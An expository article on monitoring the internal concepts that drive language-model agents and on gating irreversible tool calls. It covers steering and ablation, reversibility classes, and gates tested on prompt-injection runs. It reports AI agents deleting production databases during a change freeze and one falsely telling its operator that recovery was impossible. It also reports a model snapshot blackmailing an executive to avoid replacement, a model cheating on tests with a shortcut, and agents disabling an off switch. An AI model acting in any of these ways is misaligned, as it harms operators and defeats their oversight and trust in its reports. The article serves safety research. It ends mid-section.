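# Monitoring how a language model's internal concepts drive its actions, and stopping irreversible ones in time

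## What does it mean for an internal concept to drive a model's behaviour?

A large language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, some of which vary with concepts that a person would recognise, such as danger, deception or how much is at stake in a conversation. An internal concept of this kind drives the model's behaviour if changing the numbers that represent it, while keeping the input text the same, changes what the model does.

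Driving a model's behaviour is a stricter condition than being visible inside the model. The needle of a fuel gauge follows the level in the tank, but pushing the needle up does not make the car go further. A concept inside a model may be like the needle or like the fuel, and only watching it while the model runs does not show which. The difference now matters in practice because developers deploy language models as agents, which use tools to run code, send messages and edit databases.

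### One step of an agent

Suppose an operator asks an agent to free some space on a full server, and the agent deletes a directory of old backups. Before the model processes the request, the software around it splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models whose parameters anyone can download, reports a list of 201,088 tokens. The model receives the operator's request, the output of earlier commands and its own earlier writing as one long sequence of tokens. A few special tokens in the list are used to mark where a message begins and ends.

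The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers, one after another, revise that list. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. In the gpt-oss models it holds 2,880 numbers, and the larger of the two has 36 layers; DeepSeek (2026) reports 7,168 numbers and 61 layers for its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A layer does not overwrite what it receives. It computes a contribution F and adds it:

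h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

The last activation is therefore the token's initial list plus everything the layers have added to it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states. (The formula leaves out attention, through which a layer also draws on the activations of earlier tokens.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it as the main pathway for carrying the model's internal representation across layers. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record it. For *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers ran text through Google's Gemma-3-27B and saved the initial list and the output of each of the 62 layers. That gave 63 activations of 5,376 numbers each, or about 339,000 numbers per token.

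The simple running sum is an idealisation for some recent models. DeepSeek-V4 carries a stream four times as wide and remixes its parallel parts at every layer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that layers in the 93-layer Kimi K3 take input from a selection of the stored outputs of earlier groups of layers, with up to nine sources in the deepest layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most techniques for inspecting models implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Much of the evidence on internal concepts comes from models of the older, single-stream design.

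After the last layer, a final calculation turns the activation at the last position into one number for each entry in the token list, and a standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole chain as an embedding, a series of blocks and a readout. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and starts again. Each pass through the layers is called a forward pass, and a reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand of them.

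So far the agent has produced only text. A tool call, which is one request to run a tool with given arguments, is also text, in a format the surrounding software recognises. DeepSeek-V4 opens a block with a special marker, then writes the tool's name and the value of each argument in tagged markup. When its reasoning mode is on, its instructions require it to finish its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts) before calling any tool. OpenAI's format puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. OpenAI trained its models to use tools including a web browser and a Python environment, and developers can add functions of any kind.

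Nothing happens outside the model until ordinary software reads the block and runs the command, which deletes the backups. The software then feeds the command's output back to the model as new tokens, and the agent takes its next step. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), this loop ran for at most five rounds of tool use and stopped at the first message without a tool call. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps when it tested its model on programming tasks. Because the software executes each call, it can also hold a call before running it. A gate is a check that holds a call until a rule, a monitor or a person lets it through.

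### Concepts as directions

Researchers look for a concept direction, which is a direction in the space of activations along which the presence of a concept varies. They look for a direction because none of the 2,880 or 7,168 numbers is assigned to a particular concept, such as danger or deception. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all features are. The methods below need only the weak version, because they only require the concept being studied to be approximately a direction.

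The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They took 306 true statements, cut the last five words from each, and placed every truncated statement in two conversations that differed only in an opening instruction: in one the assistant was honest, in the other deceptive. They then looked at activations over the words of the statement alone, which are identical in both versions. If μ⁺ is the average activation in the deceptive conversations and μ⁻ the average in the honest ones, the direction is

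w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Subtracting one version from the other cancels whatever they share. The difference should reflect the intention to finish the sentence deceptively, though it may also include anything else the opening instruction changed.

A direction of this kind serves as a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. Its score for an activation h is the projection w·h, the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The score is high when the activation lies far along the direction. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for finding the boundary that best separates the two groups, gives another direction and often a more accurate probe. High accuracy can be misleading, because a probe may have memorised which words go with which label. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, a control that *Geometrically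 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

### Changing the concept: steering, ablation and coupling

A probe leaves the model unchanged, so testing whether a concept affects behaviour requires intervening on it during the forward pass. Steering does this by adding the concept direction w to the activations h, giving h + εw, where ε sets the strength. Beaglehole and colleagues steered at every layer and every token, and pushed models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and dishonesty. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it, which makes strengths comparable across directions.

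Ablation removes a direction or feature from the activations. For a direction v of length 1, the activation h becomes h − (v·h)v, which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned removal into a general test of whether erasing a property changes the model's predictions. The effects often differed from what people had expected based on the probes' accuracy. The test is not very informative unless the removal is precise. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which compares removal methods, removing random directions with the older method did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases.

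Coupling is how much a model's action changes when its internal representation of a concept changes. Papers use other names for it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, calls it causal efficacy, and counts a direction as causal only if an edit along it changes the answer more than equally large edits in random directions do. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrow the term indirect effect from the statistics of medical trials. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's effect through the aspirin is the indirect effect. In a model, an internal component plays the role of the aspirin. The experimenter keeps the input text the same, sets the component to the value a different text would have given it, and records how the output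 changes.

Coupling holds between a particular direction and a particular action, so a concept may be coupled to one thing the model does and hardly at all to another. Bajwa and Poesio steered a model along a direction for high stakes, at double strength, during low-stakes conversations. When they asked the model whether the stakes were high, its answers moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. When the model instead had to write the next reply under the same steering, the average rating from a second model, which scored the replies from 1 to 10, rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. The layer also matters, since in their model the probe read stakes best at layer 20 of 32, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10.

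### A worked example

Two invented models, each with activations of two numbers, illustrate the difference between a readable concept and a coupled one. In both, the activation is h = (2, 1) and the danger probe has direction w = (1, 0), so the probe score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Each model either takes an action or does not, and the activation determines the log-odds of acting, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of acting to the probability of not acting. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

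In the first model, the log-odds are (0, 1)·h = 1, so the model acts with probability 0.73. Adding 3w changes the activation to (5, 1) and the probe score to 5. The log-odds stay at 1 because the first number has no weight in them. The probability therefore stays at 0.73, so the concept is readable but uncoupled. In the second model, the log-odds are (0.5, 1)·h = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The same addition raises the log-odds to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97, so the concept is coupled.

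| | Activation | Probe score | Probability of acting, uncoupled model | Probability of acting, coupled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Steering: add 3w | (5, 1) | 5 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Ablation: remove w | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The probe scores are the same for both models in every row, so no number of further probe readings would distinguish them. The probabilities understate the strength of the coupling, because 0.88 leaves little room to rise. A shift of 1.5 in the log-odds would raise the probability of a rare, harmful action from 1% to a little over 4%.

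An uncoupled concept can still be a useful warning sign. If the second number in the first model happened to rise whenever the first one did, the model would act more often when the danger score was high, and an alarm on the score would often be right. But lowering the score would not prevent any actions, and the alarm would fail as soon as the two numbers stopped rising together.

In a real model, many layers of non-linear calculation lie between the activation and the action, so experimenters can't read off the weights as in the example. They have to edit the activation and run the model. Such experiments have found uncoupled concepts. Xun trained probes on Pythia, a family of small research models, at eight points in their training. The probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest point on, yet steering along the same directions had no detectable effect in 43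 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the calculations behind such probes in two model families, and reports that the parts of the network that encode a concept and the parts that generate the answer do not overlap causally. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes information that is merely encoded in a model from information that the model uses.

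### Noticing in time

An agent's choice of action can form well before it appears in the agent's text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the smaller gpt-oss model walk through a grid, fetch a key and open a door, reasoning in writing before each move. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose among the four possible moves. The median decision stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Among the 753 decisions in which the model also stated a move in its reasoning, the forced choice nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The grid task is very different from work on a company's servers, and these figures come from forced answers, not from a probe. They still suggest that an action can be largely fixed for some time before it can be seen in the written reasoning.

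A monitor has to use that interval to detect a concept coupled to a harmful action, early enough for a person or software to stop the action before the tool runs. If it tracks an uncoupled concept, it may raise false alarms and miss real harmful actions. If it tracks the right concept but raises the alarm late, the outcome depends on the action. An operator can still correct a wrong line in a draft report in a few minutes, but if the agent has deleted the only copy of the backups, an alarm even a second later is too late to prevent the loss. Lateness therefore matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects the person or agent responsible can neither undo nor adequately compensate for.

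## When can an AI agent's action not be undone?

Whether an AI agent's action can be undone depends on the action, the setting in which the agent takes it, and who would have to repair the damage. For example, the same command to delete a directory of backups, with the same arguments, may do little harm on one server and ruin a company on another. If the storage provider keeps its own copy for a week, the operator can restore the files and lose only an hour. If only the provider's engineers can reach that copy, the operator needs their help. If there is no copy, the data cannot be recovered.

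### Measuring lost access to states

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, worked on this problem before language models could use tools. A reward for carrying a box across a room gives the agent no reason to spare a vase in its path, and nobody can list every possible breakage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a general penalty from the reward:

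total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent asked to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, whereas a ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette at any reward.

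The measure d rests on reachability. In its simplest form, R(x; y) is the probability that the agent ever gets from state x to state y if it behaves in the best way for getting there. An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), which is high when the agent can no longer return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states x in the set S:

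d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a server holds two directories, each either present or deleted, which makes four possible states. With both present, the agent can reach all four. If it deletes one directory and there is no backup, it can reach only two states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both, it can reach only the current state, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. If a working backup lets the agent restore either directory, all four states remain reachable and the same commands carry a penalty of zero.

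Choosing a baseline proved difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in small grid worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The best baseline was the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action, with both versions simulated forward to catch delayed effects. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in all three main tests. The simpler measure let the agent push a box irretrievably into a corner under every baseline.

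Another test gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. When penalties were measured against a world in which the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for making states harder to reach disabled the switch. Agents penalized for any change in reachability, including gains, left it alone, but such a penalty also discourages useful changes.

The exact calculation needs a simulator for the baseline and the reachability between every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues call it intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so compared with that baseline the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The formula also gives every state the same weight, but a company cares far more about its customer records than its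 temporary files. Finally, the formula measures what the agent could still reach, but after an accident the operator needs to know what they can restore themselves.

### Five classes of tool call

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify tool calls instead of states. They compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and assigned each tool one of five classes. Some examples below come from Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files.

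| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the model | Act | 333 | Viewing pending changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | 31 | Saving a new version in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 | Creating a database table |
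| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Ask every time | 39 | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Never act without authorisation | 115 | Running a query that changes a database |

About 62% of the tools are in R0 and 21% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are in R4. The researchers prepared these draft labels with AI assistance. The labels describe what the tools can do, not how often agents do it. A tool takes the class of its most serious effect unless a rule about its arguments identifies a safer use, and any tool missing from the registry counts as R4. Safe uses can be hard to recognise. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, may still call a function that changes data.

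Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions. First, somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call. Second, the principal, meaning the person or agent whose authority is in question, must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log with the full text of every deleted record meets the first condition, but the operator may still lack the authority to put the records back, which the second requires.

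A backup can't undo a disclosure to outsiders. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company. The operator still has the list, so there is nothing to restore. Deleting the stored message doesn't make the recipient forget the names or remove any copies they have made. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, and an operator may not lower that class while the call still discloses anything. A change that triggers a notification only as a by-product keeps the class it would have without the notification. They concede that the boundary between intended deliveries and by-product notifications needs clearer guidance.

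An operator may lower the class of other calls by giving a documented reason. An agent's edit to a private file, for instance, becomes R1 if the software first saves the old version and confirms the save. When the researchers made the save fail, the call went back to R4 and the software withheld the edit in all 12 trials.

It is unclear how well different people would agree on the classes. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Of these, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the 51% match rate doesn't apply to the whole registry. Agreement was worst in R1, where it matters most because an agent may make those calls before telling anyone. The reviewer kept one of the 31 tools in that class and rated the other 30 higher,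 while 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4 kept their labels. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the repair. Both depend on the deployment, so a fixed label for each tool can't resolve these disagreements.

Tool makers also label their own tools. The protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world, and Waghmare and Sufi could translate these labels into classes for 481 tools. The resulting classes differed from the registry's for 118 of them. None of the labels covers compensation, so the translation never produces R2. It would also have let an agent call, without approval, 20 tools that the registry places in R2 or above.

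### Replaying recorded attacks

A gate built on these classes holds R2, R3 and R4 calls for approval and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the operator's existing permissions. An operator could also combine the class with a monitor's score, so that a weaker alarm can hold a less reversible call. Waghmare and Sufi applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to find out which calls it would have held.

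The runs came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Of the runs, 949 had an injected instruction and 1,209 were benign. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular tool call.

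| Rule | Attack calls held, of 29 | Approvals needed in benign runs | Successful benign runs with no approval, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Hold every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Reversibility gate, with web visits classed as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The gate does better than the rule on writing because it tracks whether the agent has read data during the session. Once the agent has read any, every call that could carry data out counts as R4, unless the operator has listed the destination as safe. This includes visiting a web page, since the requested address can contain what the agent has read. The gate held 11 more attack calls than the rule on writing, all in a simulated Slack workspace and all because it treats web visits this way. With web visits classed as ordinary reading,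 the gate held no more attack calls than the rule on writing and needed four fewer approvals. The finer grading from R1 to R4 therefore caught no additional attacks.

Either rule would interrupt people often. About 22% of the 8,761 calls in benign runs would have needed approval, and only 119 of the 770 successful benign runs would have finished without a request. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether people would still have read carefully after many requests.

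### Undoing the action and losing later work

The three conditions for restoration don't account for what other people do between the action and the repair. Waghmare and Sufi edited a text file, had a second writer change it, and then tried several ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A more cautious procedure, which restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since, kept the later work but left the agent's unwanted edit in place. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the file for a person to sort out.

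In the Git test, an agent made a commit, which is a saved version, and a colleague then added another on top of it. The undo command stepped back one version, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk. The command also failed when Git was in the middle of merging two branches. It restored the files but lost the markers that record an unfinished merge. The R1 label for saving a version therefore holds only in some circumstances.

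The tests on SQLite, a small database program, show why comparing the database's state before an action and after undoing it is not a sufficient check. In one test, the agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table also erased that row, yet the database matched its original state. In another test, the agent changed existing records. The change became permanent before the tool returned, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. The researchers could reverse the change only because they had saved the old values.

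Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the program the agent is using. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

Each of these tests used two to four small invented examples, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are. They suggest that an alarm is less useful the later it comes, even when a complete backup exists. An operator may be able to restore the old version cleanly ten minutes after a bad edit, but a day later the same restoration may destroy work a colleague has done since.

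### Scores and costs

Instead of sorting calls into classes, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each one a score between 0 and 1. Before the agent changes anything, their program searches a hand-written list of relations between tools for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change. Each step u in that sequence has a score φ(u):

- An exact inverse scores w, the confidence that the list's author has assigned to it.
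- An inverse that works only under a stated condition scores w if the condition currently holds, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w · (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or that affects the outside world, scores 0.

The whole sequence π takes the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

The gate refuses the call if no complete sequence exists or if the score is below 0.80. A plan's score is the minimum of its steps' scores, so several easy steps can't make up for an impossible one. As an invented example, suppose a plan combines an exact inverse, which scores 1, with a refund that has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, which scores 0.76. The plan scores min(1, 0.76) = 0.76, so the gate refuses the call. The average would have been 0.88, which is above the threshold.

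Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with six models in three domains, and the average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it rose for four of the six models, by 0.11 to 0.18. On retail tasks it fell for five, including the larger gpt-oss model, which dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate refused 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered goods, which may be what the customer had asked for. As the omelette example showed, an irreversible action isn't necessarily a mistake. A gate that checks only whether an action can be undone can't distinguish a return the customer wants from one nobody requested.

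Even the gains on airline tasks may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In a separate test with one small model, Kang and colleagues kept only the relations for exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so the gate refused almost every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 rise with the full list. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, because nobody had labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless.

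*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines how irreversibility affects a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. It distinguishes actions that leave the world as it was, actions with an exact inverse, actions that the agent can only compensate for, and actions for which no practical compensation exists. When a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, the correction takes no work if the action changed nothing, and only the work of carrying out the inverse if an exact one exists. Compensation always takes some work, and after an irreversible action the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. A better model or planner doesn't make the correction easier once the agent has acted.

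This principle follows directly from the definitions, so it is useful mainly as a guide to where developers should focus. They can build an undo function into their tools and arrange tasks so that irreversible steps come last. Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio ρ as the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They infer that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) · n uses of the remaining tools. That holds only if the agent uses those tools at least as often as their share of the toolset. If they make up 3 of 12 tools, the formula predicts an average of at least 3 uses in a run of 12 actions, but an agent may finish the task without using any of them.

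The experiments used simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3. When a user's instructions changed, one program went back only as far as the earliest costly action that conflicted with the new ones. It threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A second model rated the results of the two approaches almost equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

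The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat the same call as irreversible if it delivers content to an outsider. A correction fixes an invitation with the wrong date, since the recipient only needs the correct date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. If a gate must assign a single class to a whole email tool, R4 is the safer choice, though people will have to approve many harmless invitations.

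### An agent's own account of the damage

After an accident, an operator often turns first to the agent that caused it for advice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work and that a rollback would not work.

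Gizmodo reported that Lemkin recovered the database himself after the agent had told him this was impossible. The Stack quoted Replit's quick-start guide as stating that a rollback reverts database changes along with everything else. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. He later told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account.

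A false report that data can't be recovered can become true if the operator believes it, because saved copies expire. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists seven days of history for a production database on the Core plan. An operator who believes the report and doesn't check again for eight days may no longer be able to restore the data.

People can be wrong about recovery too. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental businesses, from its cloud provider, Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that early messages with Railway indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Neither the agent's claim nor the support desk's first reply is good evidence of whether data can be recovered.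 A restoration tested beforehand is much better evidence.

The agent deleted the storage volume with a single request, sent with an access token through Railway's programming interface. Abdelwahab reproduces the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. Tom's Hardware reports that such a request took effect immediately and with no way to undo it, while a person who made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. The agent's call would have been R3 under the five classes, because the customer couldn't restore the data but the provider could. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface as well, which required no change to the model. A customer can now reverse the same call without help during that time, but can't undo the interruption to the service.

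## How do researchers show that an internal concept causes an action?

A delay like Railway's applies to every deletion, whatever led the agent to request it. A monitor that watches for a concept such as desperation could single out the dangerous requests, but its operator needs to know whether desperation contributes to them or only occurs alongside them. Probe readings can't show which, so researchers steer or ablate the concept and compare what the model does on the same text with and without the intervention.

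Researchers also push the model's internal state by the same amount in random directions, because any large enough push disturbs the model's calculations and may make it behave strangely. If a push towards desperation produces more blackmail and the random pushes do not, the effect comes from the push's direction rather than its size.

### Three measures of a causal effect

The steering effect is the difference in the probability of an action a between adding the concept direction w and adding a random direction r of the same length:

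steering effect = P(a | x, h + εw) − P(a | x, h + εr)

Here x is the input text, h + εw is the steered activation, and the second term is an average over many random directions.

The flip rate under ablation measures how much the model's actions depend on a concept that is already present. The experimenter removes the direction in each of n cases and counts the actions that change:

flip rate = (number of cases in which the action changes) / n

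An agent samples its tokens at random, so two runs on the same text can end differently even when nothing has been altered. Experimenters therefore either record only the most probable answer or run each case many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. They again remove random directions as a control.

The normalised indirect effect turns the indirect effect into a share: how much of the difference between two texts passes through the concept. Suppose an action is likelier after text x′ than after text x. With m as the log-odds of the action, and c as the concept's part of the activation, which the experimenter carries over from x′ to x:

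normalised indirect effect = [m(x; c from x′) − m(x)] / [m(x′) − m(x)]

A normalised indirect effect of 0 means that none of the difference passes through the concept, and 1 means that all of it does. In the invented coupled model from the first section, the log-odds are half the danger number plus the second number. If x gives the activation (2, 1) and x′ gives (5, 3), the log-odds are 2 and 5.5, a difference of 3.5. Changing only the danger number gives (5, 1), which raises the log-odds from 2 to 3.5. The normalised indirect effect is therefore 1.5/3.5, or 0.43, and the other 57% of the difference comes through the second number.

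### Finding 171 emotion directions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, which gave one direction per emotion.

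Some of these directions also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main axes along which those activations varied, and removed these axes from every emotion direction. They expect some confounds remain. A steering experiment can show that a direction affects behaviour, but labelling the direction "desperate" requires evidence that it represents desperation and not, for example, time pressure.

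To check that each direction matched the emotion it was named after, the researchers ran the directions over a large collection of other documents. Each responded most strongly to passages that expressed its emotion. A direction that only detected emotional vocabulary might also pass that test, so they wrote prompts that differed in a single number. In one set, a user reports having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction responded more strongly and the "calm" direction more weakly. In a similar pair of prompts, the "terrified" direction showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams in the early layers. The difference appeared in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context.

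The researchers first tested causation on the model's choices between activities. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and had the model choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

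Then they steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time is chosen about 77% of the time. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the size of the steering effect closely followed the correlation they had measured without steering (r = 0.85), so the experiment reproduced a pattern already present in the unaltered model.

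### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that this experiment used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, the snapshot used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

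Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. General damage to the model's calculations would not readily explain these opposite effects. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage over the executive. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail. An operator who steers a model away from an unpleasant emotion may therefore remove a restraint on its behavior.

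A second set of tests gave the model programming tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that the test lists all shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, spiked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating of this kind, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

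The text did not always show what had changed inside the model. When researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the tests passed. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no visible emotion. Someone who looked only for emotional language would have missed those cases.

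A high reading on the "desperate" direction can reflect someone else's emotion rather than the model's own next action. In the blackmail scenario, the reading first rose as the model processed emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again when the model reasoned about its own situation, with seven minutes left, and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, rather than the assistant's lasting state.

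*Gemotions*, a small outside replication, applies the same method to Google's Gemma4-31B and gives weaker support. It reports blackmail in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition, differences of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. The 86% baseline also leaves little room for an increase.

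### How the Jacobian lens finds concepts

Unlike the emotion study, which began with a list of concepts the researchers chose, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's own vocabulary. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

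If someone slightly changes one number in an activation, the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones shift a little. A Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later number. For a single prompt, the table mixes the model's general readiness to express a concept with the use to which that particular prompt puts it. Averaging over many contexts keeps mainly the general part. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over token positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

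J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation h by J gives its approximate average effect on the last layer. The model's usual final step, with its readout matrix W, then turns the result into a probability for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

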